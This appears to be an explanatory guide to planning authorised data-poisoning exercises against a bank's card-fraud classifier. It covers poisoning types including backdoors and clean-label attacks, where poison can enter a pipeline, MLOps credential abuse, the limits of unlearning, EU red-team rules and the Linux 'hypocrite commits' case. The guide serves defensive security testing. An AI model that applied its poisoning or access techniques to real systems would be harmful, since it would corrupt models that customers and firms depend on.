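# How to run simulated data poisoning exercises safely against deployed machine-learning pipelines

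## What a data poisoning exercise is and why it needs special care

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In a data poisoning exercise, a team rehearses such an attack with the system owner's permission. The team plants altered records in the training data to find out whether the system accepts them, whether they change the model, and whether anyone raises an alarm.

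Data poisoning is older than today's large models. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a kind of attack on spam filters that researchers had described by 2008. A dishonest firm floods people with junk mail that mentions a competitor's name, the filter learns to treat the name as a sign of junk, and the competitor's real offers then land in the spam folder. The firm does this just by sending email, without breaking into any system. The paper also cites research in which companies that work with machine learning named poisoning as the threat they feared most. Fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model, according to Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*.

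Researchers have directly studied how poisoning affects models, but the methods for running exercises come largely from neighbouring fields, especially security testing and incident response.

An invented example makes it easier to quantify the damage from poisoning. A bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to flag fraudulent card payments. Every week it trains a new version on the past 25 days of transactions. These total 2,000,000, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, or an average of 80,000 transactions and 400 frauds a day. The model's catch rate, the share of frauds it flags, is 90%, so it flags 360 frauds a day and misses 40.

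### One record's way through the pipeline

A pipeline is the series of steps that collects, labels and stores data, then trains, tests and deploys a model. An attacker could interfere as early as data collection. For example, when a cardholder buys a pair of shoes, the bank's payment system records the amount, the time, the shop and the card, so anyone with a card can add records to the bank's data by making purchases.

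The record then needs a label, fraud or genuine. At the invented bank, it counts as genuine unless the cardholder disputes the payment or an analyst marks it as fraud. A false dispute or a dishonest analyst can change the label without anyone touching the database. Once the bank stores the record, an insider or an intruder with the right access could edit it directly. Programs also compute derived tables at this stage, such as the average sale at each shop. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, treats intake and storage as separate duties, first to check that data arrives uncompromised and then to keep it that way.

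Once a week the training program reads the stored records and fits a new model. At this stage an attacker might target the training code, or a ready-made model from outside if the bank starts from one. The bank holds some records back and tests the new model on them. If some of the held-back records have been altered too, agreeing with them raises the model's score. Even a clean test set can miss an attack, because many poisoning attacks leave a model's validation performance unchanged, as Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*.

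If the model passes, the bank promotes it, or puts it into service. An attacker with access at that step could swap the model file or lower the score that a new model must reach. The bank then monitors the model's results, which feed back into the data used for training. For example, a payment that this week's model blocks never becomes a completed purchase, so this week's model affects next week's training data. Esfandiari and colleagues describe a stronger version of this loop, in which poisoning spreads between models that get their data by querying other models.

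The NSA guidance lists maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage of a system's life except planning. It calls for fresh verification whenever new data enters the model, which for the bank means every week. Its rule of thumb for monitoring is that slow change probably means drift, where a model becomes outdated as conditions change, while abrupt change more likely means an attack. This rule is a weak guide to subtler kinds of poisoning, which may change almost nothing that a bank routinely measures.

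### What poison can do to a model

The usual reference for the vocabulary is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, came out in March 2025. It has a long part on predictive models, which include fraud classifiers, and it sorts poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal. NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions on their own.

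*Availability poisoning*, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate, makes the model worse at nearly everything. If it pushed the bank's catch rate down to 70%, the model would miss 120 frauds a day instead of 40, and the bank would notice. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance metrics usually reveal such attacks because the drop is large. But the drop may become visible only once the model is in testing or in service.

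*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. For example, the attacker might want payments from one card to pass. A broader variant targets a whole subpopulation, such as every payment at one chain of petrol stations. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". One reason may be that the damage is hard to distinguish from normal variation. If the bank misses four extra frauds out of 400 in a day, its catch rate falls from 90% to 89%, but chance alone typically moves the number of catches by about six in either direction.

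A *backdoor* is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the classic demonstration, which Cinà and colleagues retell, a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it bore a yellow sticker, but read other signs normally. The attacker must first place the trigger in the training data and later present it to the finished model. Because the backdoor has no effect until that second step, an exercise can be somewhat safer, provided that no real customer's payment happens to contain the trigger.

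In *clean-label poisoning*, which can be used for any of these aims, the attacker controls what the records contain but not their labels, so every altered record still carries a label that a reviewer would accept. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label. The bank is in a similar position because a fraudster can make purchases, but cardholders and analysts decide what counts as fraud. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than ordinary ones, but an attacker who can't control the labels is more realistic.

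Poisoning remains difficult outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over training. But the real cases in the 2025 taxonomy all involved systems that kept updating themselves on new data, as the bank's does. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify the family.

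### How an exercise differs from a benchmark and a penetration test

Researchers often test poisoning in the laboratory. *MUBox* (2025), a typical benchmark, evaluates methods that remove the influence of training data from a model. It gave wrong labels to 2,500 and then 5,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, trained a model on the result and compared how well different methods repaired the damage. Such work can rank algorithms, but it cannot show whether the bank's intake check would have rejected the records or whether the analyst on duty would have read the alert. Even in the laboratory, Cinà and colleagues conclude, open problems still hold back testing methods and benchmarks for poisoning.

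A poisoning exercise resembles a penetration test, in which testers with permission try to break into a network or an application, show that they got in, and report the weakness. But a poisoning exercise may involve no break-in, since altered records can enter the pipeline by the same route as legitimate ones. A penetration tester also knows at once whether a password worked, while a poisoning team can measure the effect of a planted record, one that it added or altered for the exercise, only after a training run.

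The roles come from security testing. The *red team* plays the attacker. The *blue team* defends the system and may not know that an exercise is under way. A small *control team* knows about the exercise, manages its risks and can stop it. At the bank, the red team might be two security engineers, and the blue team might be the data engineers and fraud analysts who normally handle alerts. The head of fraud modelling could sit on the control team with a colleague from security.

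### Why a planted record is hard to take back

Planted data is harder to remove than the test login from a penetration test, which an administrator can simply delete. Suppose the bank's red team plants a record on the first of the month and deletes it on the tenth. By then, the nightly backups have copied it, and the program that computes shop averages has included it in a table where no single row corresponds to it. Another department may also have taken an extract for its own model. According to the NSA guidance, inaccurate data can compromise both the models trained on it and any further models that build on those. The red team keeps a manifest, a protected list that identifies every planted record, but the team can use it to find the copies only if someone has kept track of them.

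Removing the record's influence from the model is harder still. At least one weekly training run has since adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, using a dataset that included the record. Deleting the record from the database doesn't change those weights. Removing data from a trained model is called *machine unlearning*, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between exact and approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data, either from scratch or from a checkpoint (a saved earlier state). Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to cancel the data's influence, which takes less computing.

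Unlearning methods that avoid full retraining are unreliable against poison. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) across several types of attack and model, in which the methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour even when given a list containing only poisoned samples. In *MUBox*, success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack, and one method failed to keep the model accurate once the number of mislabelled images doubled. Full retraining is more reliable, but it requires a complete list of the poisoned samples. *Potion* (2024), which deals with poison that defenders have only partly identified, warns that the undiscovered samples bring the trigger back even after full retraining.

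Removing poisoned data should be easier after an exercise than after a real incident, because the red team knows exactly what it planted. The team would lose that advantage if it forgot about a copy in a derived table.

The effects of poisoning can also be delayed or last for weeks. A record stays in the bank's training window for 25 days, so three or four weekly models learn from it, and the last of them can remain in service until about day 32. If the bank trains every model from scratch and the record has left no other traces, its influence ends there. If each new model starts from last week's weights, the record's influence has no fixed end date, and Esfandiari and colleagues cite work in which further training could not remove a poisoned model's errors. A backdoor might have no visible effect until a payment with the trigger arrives.

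Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of planted records, even though the NSA guidance recommends it as a way to outnumber a small amount of poison. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of zeros to fours, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled fives, sixes, eights and nines. When they put the patch on new fives, sixes, eights and nines, the classifier called them 7 only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled zeros to fours without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never labelled digits without a patch as 7.

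The proposed explanation is that, in the poisoned images alone, the false label could go with either the kind of digit or the patch, and the clean images show that it goes with the patch. In the language-model experiments, the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data but lacked the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues did not follow a pipeline over time, so applying their results on digits to a bank is an inference. There is still reason for concern, because planted transactions are designed to resemble genuine ones and the mix in a rolling window changes every week. A record that had no effect in a small trial, or on the first week's model, could affect a later model. Finding no harm when testing the planted records alone is therefore poor evidence that they are safe to release into the full pipeline.

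### Two meanings of "detection degrades"

When detection degrades in a fraud system, the deployed model may catch fewer real cases. If a bank faces 400 frauds a day and its catch rate falls from 90% to 85%, the model misses 60 a day instead of 40, and the extra 20 cost customers or the bank money.

An exercise can also make defenders worse at spotting poison. Suppose an automatic check compares each day's records with those of the previous month. If the red team's records stay in that month's data, the next batch of similar records will look more normal than it should. An analyst who has twice traced a strange cluster of records back to a drill may also be slower to report a third.

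The catch rate and the checks can fail separately. A backdoor could get past every check while leaving the catch rate at 90%, and a clumsy availability attack could ruin the catch rate but set off alarms within the hour. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that effective poisoning of a once-clean source is always statistically detectable, but only in the sense that a test can do better than guessing. That is much weaker than a guarantee that the checks will produce an alert an analyst would act on.

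The two meanings overlap when the model is itself a security detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors of attacks on industrial control systems that operators often retrain on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during training can cause the detector to miss a real attack later. The bank's classifier checks for fraud but does not check whether its training data has been tampered with, so its catch rate does not measure how well the blue team detects poison.

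## How close to production the test should run

The bank could rehearse a poisoning attack in a meeting room, on a copied dataset, or on the live system that approves customers' payments. Tests closer to production reveal more about the bank's real defences but put more at risk. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software-security nonprofit, notes that training data mostly stays in the development environment, but that a model that keeps learning from live use brings some of that data into the live environment. The bank trains its model on its own payment history, so even a test of the training data touches production.

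A bank that wants to run a poisoning exercise has to assemble its own plan from security testing and ordinary machine-learning practice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on important financial firms, contains no ready-made protocol for such an exercise, and neither does the European Central Bank (ECB) guidance on these tests. The NSA guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) co-wrote, is about protecting data rather than rehearsing attacks on it. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* comes closer, with separate tests for poisoned training data, poisoned fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and poisoning of a model in use, but testing a dataset or a model is only part of an exercise. The bank can choose from roughly five levels of realism.

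### Five levels of realism

In a *discussion exercise*, people talk through an attack without touching any system. A facilitator might tell the bank's managers that 300 customers have suddenly disputed payments at one chain of shops, and ask who could stop Friday's training run. The answers may show that nobody has the authority, or that two teams each believe the other keeps the old models. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) recommends such discussions partly because managers and other less technical people can take part. But participants can only describe how they believe the checks work. If somebody has switched off an intake filter, they may never find out, and the managers may leave overconfident. A discussion can also spoil a later covert test if it includes the people whose reactions the bank wants to observe.

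In an *offline test on a frozen dataset*, the red team works on a saved copy of the 2,000,000 transactions. It trains one model with the planted records and, for comparison, trains another the same way without them. Because neither model handles real payments, the team can use harmful poison and repeat the training many times to separate the poison's effect from chance.

A single snapshot misses the effect of time, because a planted record normally influences three or four weekly models. The bank can recover some of this by replaying 53 days of stored transactions as five weekly runs, ending on days 25, 32, 39, 46 and 53. It also needs to restore the labels as they stood on each of those days. Cardholders may take weeks to dispute a payment, so a snapshot saved in June will label as fraud some payments that were labelled genuine when the April model was trained. Even a careful replay cannot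 show how the records would get in or whether anyone would notice. The copy is also a risk, because it puts customers' data in another place and a colleague could later mistake the poisoned version for the clean one.

A *full copy of the pipeline* adds the intake checks, the training job, the tests before promotion and the alerts. The bank can find out whether a check rejects the poison, whether a poisoned model would pass the tests, and how long it takes to restore the previous version. But a copy is more orderly than the real pipeline. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes simulated environments with artificial attacks as static and sterile, while in Microsoft's real cloud, machines came and went and new software arrived erratically. The paper was explaining why intrusion detection lacks good benchmarks, but the objection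 also applies to a copied pipeline, where, for example, nobody is on call for the alerts. The copy can also damage the original if engineers clone the configuration files with the live passwords still in them, because the copied training job may then write to live storage.

In a *parallel training run*, the bank copies the live feed, adds planted records to the copy and uses it to train a second model every week. The bank never promotes this model, so it can score the same 80,000 payments a day as the live one without affecting any of them. This shows how the poison behaves amid current shopping habits and fraud, which no saved dataset contains. But the planted records join the feed after the intake, so the run doesn't test the intake checks. The second model also doesn't influence its own future training data, because only the live model decides which payments go through. The worst accident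 would be promoting the poisoned model, so this option depends on strict technical isolation.

The most realistic option is to send *harmless records through the live intake*. The red team could use test cards to make ordinary purchases at a shop that the bank controls, then check whether the purchases reach the training data and whether anybody asks about them. The Office 365 security team used a similar method to test a new model that looked for unusual activity. It had no test data, so it created an account called "eviluser", gave it arbitrary activity and checked that the account came top of the list of alerts. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who describe the test, recommend this method only as a sanity check, since invented activity may not resemble a real attacker's.

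Harmless purchases have a similar limit, because they show that an attacker could get records into the training data but not how poisoned records would affect the model. They also become real entries in the bank's history. Twenty purchases would make up one in 100,000 of the training records. Twenty false fraud labels would be a much larger change, affecting one in 500 of the fraud cases. Even a small number of records may not be safe, since a few well-chosen ones can sometimes have a large effect.

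### Why access needs a live test

Laboratory studies of poisoning usually begin with the altered data already in place, so they don't test whether an attacker could have put it there. That depends on passwords, permissions and staff habits, which a copy of the production system reproduces badly.

X-Force Red is an IBM team that attacks clients' systems with their permission. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, team members Hawkins and Thompson studied three commercial platforms on which companies build and run models: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI. They found that an attacker with a valid login could poison training data as well as steal data and models. Attackers commonly find such logins on shared drives, internal web pages and staff computers, or trick employees into giving them away. Hawkins and Thompson also report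 a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, so a company can't assume its security software would raise an alarm.

*Becoming the trainer*, a follow-up by Hawkins, describes attacks the team has carried out for clients. In one, the attacker starts with a phishing email and eventually reaches a data scientist's computer, which holds a login for the training platform. A notebook on the platform (a document that mixes code with notes) contains the password to a separate system that tracks the company's models. In another, an account with only read access to the training platform can still replace a model because it can write to the storage behind the platform, which a review of the platform's own permissions would miss.

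A copy of the bank's pipeline might contain none of these mistakes. The engineer who builds it will probably create new accounts and has no reason to leave an old password in a notebook. The red team could then fail to get into the copy even though the same attack would have worked on the real pipeline.

Hawkins does not report how often such attempts succeed. In the follow-up, "poisoning" also means swapping a model file for one that runs the attacker's code, which is different from altering training records. The X-Force work is therefore good evidence that access can be easier than a company expects, but it doesn't show what poisoned transactions would do to the bank's fraud model.

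### Splitting the attack path

The main safety measure is to split the attack path (the attacker's route from first step to final goal) between the live system and a copy. The red team uses a harmless record on the live system to test whether an attacker could write to the training data. It studies the effects of poison only on the copy.

A copy of the pipeline is a good place to measure the effect of poison, because a training program given the same data, code and settings should produce nearly the same model wherever it runs. The copy still leaves out how a live model affects its own future data, and permissions and staff behaviour are much harder to copy.

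Ordinary security testing has precedents for working outside production. Hawkins advises testers to do the model-swapping step there, to reduce the impact on the business while still testing the security controls. The ECB describes a "collaborative proof-of-concept" for weaknesses that are too risky to demonstrate on production systems. The red and blue teams collect evidence that the attack would work, usually by trying parts of it with dummy data or on test systems.

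During the covert phase of an EU test, however, this kind of collaboration is a last resort, so a bank that plans the split from the beginning is going beyond the precedent. The split may fit better after the covert phase, when the European Commission requires the red and blue teams to hold a joint exercise within ten weeks. That exercise can cover issues the teams could not test earlier.

The weak point of running harmless records through the live pipeline and poison through a copy is that a harmless record may pass live checks that a harmful one would fail, since a good check reacts to the features that make a record harmful. The red team should therefore send its poison through copies of the intake checks instead of placing it directly in the copied training table. Someone also has to confirm that the copied checks have the same version and settings as the live ones.

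The red team should also limit the poison it uses on the copy to what it could have inserted in the live test. If it could add purchases but not change labels, it should use clean-label poisoning. If it managed to add 20 records a day, it shouldn't test 2,000. Otherwise the bank would spend money defending against an attack that the live test gave it no reason to expect.

### How a leg-up joins the two parts

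The red team may never reach the training data. EU rules allow for this with the *leg-up*, which the European Commission defines as help or information the control team gives the testers so they can continue when they can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. It can be information, such as how a system works, or access to a system.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) argues that real attackers may have months to prepare and may ignore the legal and ethical limits that bind testers. A red team that gets stuck after a few weeks has therefore not shown that the system is safe. If the test stopped there, the bank would also learn nothing about the defences the team had not reached.

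Suppose the bank gives its red team four weeks to find a way to edit stored transactions. If the team fails, the control team lends it an ordinary data engineer's account. The results still record the failure, which counts in the bank's favor, and the test then checks whether anyone notices that account altering a record. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) asks testers to settle beforehand what each leg-up (help of this kind) consists of, who grants it and by when, and how the testers request it.

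The ECB excludes leg-ups that hand the testers their target or switch off a security control. If the red team's target is to alter the training table, the control team can't give it the password to that table. The engineer's account must still leave the red team some work to do before it can alter the table. Bypassing the intake checks on the copy would amount to switching off a control, so the team shouldn't do that either.

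Moving from the live system to the copy works like a leg-up, because the control team lets the red team continue as if its poison had reached the intake. This adapts the EU version, which normally keeps the testers on live systems. Since the test assumes that the poison got in, the bank can conclude that someone with a data engineer's account could poison the model, but not that an outsider could.

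### The argument over live testing

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and other firms that matter to the whole financial system must undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that only the act and its technical standards are binding, while the TIBER-EU framework is guidance on how to comply. The standards require covert tests of live production systems, with at least 12 weeks of active testing.

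The European Commission gives two main reasons. Security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the outcome. Conventional penetration tests also often examine one system in isolation, so they miss how an organisation's people, processes and technology would cope with a complete attack. The Commission gives no figures for how much difference secrecy makes, but the argument is plausible for poisoning, where much depends on how individual analysts respond to an alert.

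One argument against testing close to production is that a training run may not be cleanly reversible. A tester who takes over a server can usually give back control, but deleting planted records does not undo what a model learned from them. This objection is weaker for a model that never goes into service. If the bank trains every model from scratch, it can delete the poisoned one.

Serious harm starts when a poisoned model is promoted to production. If a poisoned model with a catch rate of 85% stays in service for a week, it misses 140 extra frauds, and rollback cannot undo them. The bank also records those payments as genuine until cardholders dispute them. The next model could therefore learn to repeat the poisoned model's mistakes, even if the bank has already deleted every planted record.

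The two positions are closer than they first appear. The European Commission itself lists the loss or modification of data among the dangers of live testing, requires a risk assessment, and forbids testers to modify information in an uncontrolled way. Its rules don't require a poisoning test, although the ECB expects at least one scenario that compromises data integrity, and poisoning would qualify. Testers could covertly test access on the live system and carry out the poisoning on a copy, which would meet most of the concerns on both sides. The supervising authority would decide whether this counts as a complete test of the scenario.

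The drawback of the split is that nobody learns whether the person who approves new models would have approved the poisoned one. The bank could disconnect approval from release, then send that person the test results from a parallel run. But if the disconnection failed, a poisoned model would start evaluating real payments. For a first exercise, it seems better to leave the approval decision untested.

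### The choice for the card-fraud classifier

The invented bank could begin with a short discussion among the control team only, since a wider one would warn the blue team. The red team would then replay the 53 days of history, partly to learn which kinds of planted record matter. It would also check the 20 purchases it plans to make on the live system. Five weekly models trained with those purchases should differ from their comparison models no more than repeated runs on identical data differ from each other. The team needs the full dataset for this check because extra clean data made poison much more effective in the digit experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

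Next, in the live test, the red team makes its 20 purchases over a week, using test cards at a shop that the bank controls. It also spends up to four weeks looking for a way to edit stored transactions. If it fails, it gets to use the engineer's account. Once it can make an edit, it changes one field on one of its own purchases and does not change any customer's record. The control team confirms that the weekly training job would have picked up the planted records, and a filter removes them before training starts.

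The red team tries real poison only after that, on a full copy of the pipeline and with no more access than it had on the live system. A parallel training run would roughly double the cost of weekly training, and the bank has little reason to pay for it unless the five replayed weeks give very different results.

Suppose nobody notices the purchases reaching the training data, and nobody notices when the red team edits stored records, which it can do only after the leg-up. On the copy, poison made only of purchases has no measurable effect, while edited records cause the model to miss most of the fraud at one chain of petrol stations. The bank's more urgent problem is then a dishonest engineer or an engineer's stolen account, rather than a fraudster making purchases, and it could start by adding an alert for edits to stored transactions.

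## Who authorises the exercise and what the rules forbid

At the bank, the control team has to decide when to lend the red team an engineer's account and whether each training run may go ahead. The European rules on simulated attacks provide the most detailed template for such a team.

### The control team

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) asks for a control team "as small as possible" but sets no number, because firms differ in size and complexity. Each extra member might tip off the blue team, in which case the supervising authority may refuse to certify the test. But the team also needs people who can run a project, know the systems and have the authority to make critical decisions, so the ECB prefers experts with broad knowledge. Lawyers and purchasing staff help only when the team needs them, and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

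The firm's board delegates management of the test to a control team lead. The lead needs a mandate to take full control of the process, direct access to senior management, and a deputy who is available at all times. The bank needs the deputy because its training job runs every week, including when the lead is on holiday. The team usually also includes a senior executive, such as the chief information officer, to whom the lead can bring difficult decisions in confidence.

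The control team must work independently of both the red team and the blue team, but it has to know what the blue team is doing, so the bank might give it read access to the alert queue. The ECB's estimates for a full test, from preparation to closure, add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours for the control team's lead and 250 to 530 for each other member. The bank's exercise is much smaller, but the lead will still need time away from other duties.

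The ECB guidance doesn't mention machine-learning roles. A poisoning exercise needs the people responsible for the data, the model and its promotion, although in a small firm one person may hold all three roles. The data owner knows which derived tables and extracts contain copies of the transactions. The model owner, here the head of fraud modelling, can judge whether a lower catch rate is likely to be due to chance. The promotion owner can keep a model out of service.

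The bank may want to test how some of these people react. The data engineers who handle alerts belong to the blue team, so their manager could represent the data on the control team instead, unless the manager also handles alerts. The person who approves new models can join the control team because the bank's first exercise doesn't test that approval. If a later exercise did test it, the control team would need someone else who could block a release.

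### Who has to approve the plan

Under the European Commission regulation, the firm's management body and the supervising authority must both approve the document that sets the scope. The control team and the authority then approve the red team's plan, which must list the techniques that the testers may and may not use. The control team lead and the test managers, who oversee the test for the authority, must both agree to any later changes to the targets or the timetable. The lead may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to data or to critical services.

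The regulation binds only certain financial firms, including systemically important banks, payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest insurers and trading venues. Authorities can exempt one of these firms if its risks don't justify a test, and they can add others. Each test begins with a notice from the authority. Hospitals, retailers and most other organisations can use the regulation only as a model.

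When a firm starts an exercise on its own, no outside official can object to the plan. The invented bank could ask its internal auditors to fill that role by reviewing the choice of control team and the risk assessment. The board should still approve the scope, because the head of fraud modelling has no authority to accept risks on behalf of customers and other departments.

### Six risks, translated

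Article 5 of the regulation lists six types of risk that the control team must consider. The examples on the right apply them to the bank.

| Risk in the regulation | Possible case in a poisoning exercise |
|---|---|
| Outside testers get access to sensitive information | A hired red team receives the frozen dataset of 2,000,000 payments and keeps a copy |
| The test breaks the rules, for example through a leak or unethical conduct, and loses its certificate | A tester mentions the exercise to a data engineer, who starts looking for odd purchases |
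| A crisis or an incident escalates | An analyst finds the planted purchases and the bank halts all model updates |
| The red team interrupts critical activities or corrupts data | A script meant to edit one planted purchase changes every purchase at that shop |
| The blue team interrupts critical activities or corrupts data | Engineers delete a whole day of transactions to get rid of three suspicious ones |
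| The firm does not fully restore the affected systems | Planted records survive in the table of shop averages after the bank deletes the originals |

Damage by the blue team is easy to overlook. Deleting one day of transactions would remove 80,000 records, or 4% of the training data, including 400 frauds. If fraudsters had started using a new method that day, the next model would have less evidence of it. The manifest wouldn't help repair the damage, because it identifies only the records the red team planted. The control team therefore also needs a record of what the blue team deletes or changes.

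The regulation also covers the risks that both teams pose to third parties. Suppose the bank sends its fraud labels to a database that other banks use. A false label on purchases at one shop could then lead those banks to decline payments from the shop's real customers.

The list covers corrupted data but not models trained on it, so the bank should add the promotion of a poisoned model as a seventh risk.

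### Google's limits on targets and data

Google's AI red team simulates data poisoning, among other attacks. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) sets out some of the team's rules. The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. It never has access to real customer data, and if it finds a weakness that might expose such data, it takes steps to avoid touching any. It creates synthetic accounts as targets to keep the attacks realistic, and it keeps a detailed activity log.

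This is a company's short description of its own practice and doesn't explain how the team carries out a poisoning exercise. The limits on targets are still easy to adopt, and the bank's test cards and shop already fit them.

The ban on customer data is harder to obey, because the bank's training data consists of customers' payments. For the tests on the copy, the red team could write its planted records without seeing the dataset. A modeller who already works with the data and knows about the exercise would then add the records, train the model and return only the scores. This is realistic for simulating an outside fraudster, who wouldn't have the dataset either, but less so for simulating a dishonest engineer, who could study the data before choosing what to change.

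The lent engineer's account can open customers' records on the live system. Restricting the account would change the permissions the bank wants to test. The bank could instead accept some exposure, allow the red team to search only for its own card numbers, and have the control team check the searches afterwards. Google's rule, read strictly, would forbid this step.

### The "hypocrite commits" case

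In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without its owners' permission, though they contained the technical risk. Developers change the kernel by emailing patches, or proposed code changes, to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. The researchers sent patches with deliberate flaws to learn whether reviewers would catch them.

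Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they used an analysis program to find three places where the code was one condition short of a security flaw. They also found three real but minor bugs. For each bug they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that appeared to fix it but supplied the missing condition. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and offered a correct one.

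In April 2021, a member of the same research group sent more poor-quality patches, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, assumed they were another round of the experiment. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that he prepared to remove 190 of the university's earlier patches and set aside 68 more for manual review. He also told maintainers to reject future patches from the university unless someone could show that they were valid. The university suspended the research.

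More than 80 developers then helped re-examine the university's past work, as TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports. The review found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The April patches turned out to belong to a different project, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes them as superfluous and poor, but sent in good faith.

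The researchers' defence was partly sound. Their safeguards worked, and they argued that exposing a weakness in the review process would lead to better tools and a safer kernel. They admitted from the start that they had wasted maintainers' time. They didn't ask the university's ethics board beforehand because they didn't regard the work as research on people, and the board later agreed. The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explains that they didn't ask the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout".

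A control team could have solved much of the problem of secrecy. A few leading kernel developers could have known about the experiment while the reviewers did not. Wu and Lu (2021) came close to this view when they withdrew their paper from a security conference, writing that they should have had community leaders approve the goals and methods beforehand. If those leaders had also held a list of the flawed patches, they would have known at once in April which patches belonged to the experiment, and might have avoided much of the emergency review.

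Leaders with inside knowledge might also have improved the experiment. A reader who had reviewed a patch, commenting under Corbet's *Looking back at the UMN episode* (2021), maintains that a supposed flaw was harmless because of how the surrounding code worked. Corbet also reports that by September, Kroah-Hartman had apologised for yelling at the researchers and said the wider security community was thankful that people were now thinking about malicious patches.

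The Linux kernel project's rules are now stricter than those the withdrawal letter proposed. The *Researcher Guidelines* in its documentation require researchers studying developers' behaviour to fully inform every developer involved and get their explicit agreement, so permission from a few leaders would not be enough for a covert test. The bank has more authority to arrange its test because it is an employer testing its own staff in their ordinary work.

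A company can authorise a data poisoning exercise only on its own systems. Suppose it trains a model on a public encyclopaedia and wants to know whether altered articles would get into the training data. If it edited the live site, volunteers would spend time finding and correcting the errors, and other companies might train on the altered articles. It can alter its own downloaded copy instead.

### Draft rules for the card-fraud exercise

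The rules of engagement turn these limits into instructions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt the formal rules that are usual in other security testing. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported the preparatory stage where tester and host would agree such rules. Some teams may have agreed rules without publishing them, so the review is better evidence of what the papers report than of what teams do.

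Because of the European Commission's ban on uncontrolled changes to information, the rules have to say exactly which changes the red team may make. For the invented bank, they could read as follows:

1. On the live system, the red team may add purchases through the normal intake and edit one of its own purchases in the stored transactions. It may use harmful poison only on the copy of the pipeline. It may not write to any other data store.
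2. The red team may add no more than 20 purchases to the live system during the whole exercise.
3. The red team may not copy or change any customer's record on the live system. On the copy, it may not aim poison at people because of their nationality, religion or health, or at customers whom the bank has recorded as vulnerable.
4. No planted record may influence a real payment, a credit decision or a report to the police. Nobody may promote a model that has learned from planted records.
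5. The red team stops on day 35, when its accounts expire. The filter that removes planted records from the training data stays on until at least day 60.
6. The red team may not use a supplier's system until the supplier has agreed in writing.
7. Customers' payments stay on the bank's own systems. The control team confirms the deletion of every copy made for the exercise.
8. The bank authorises the red team's work within these rules and will not treat it as misconduct.

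The limit in the second rule covers the whole exercise because planted records accumulate. If the red team could add 20 purchases every week, about 70 could be in the 25-day training window at once. The bank loses little by following the third rule, since a test aimed at one chain of petrol stations can show whether poisoning can target a group, without producing a method for harming a particular kind of customer.

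The fifth rule gives the red team four weeks to look for a way to edit transactions and one more week with the lent account. A purchase made on day 35 could remain in the training window until day 60, so the bank has to keep the filter on after the red team stops. The Commission also requires testers to have "scope and date kill switches", which prevent their tools from working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date. In this exercise, expiring accounts enforce the date limit.

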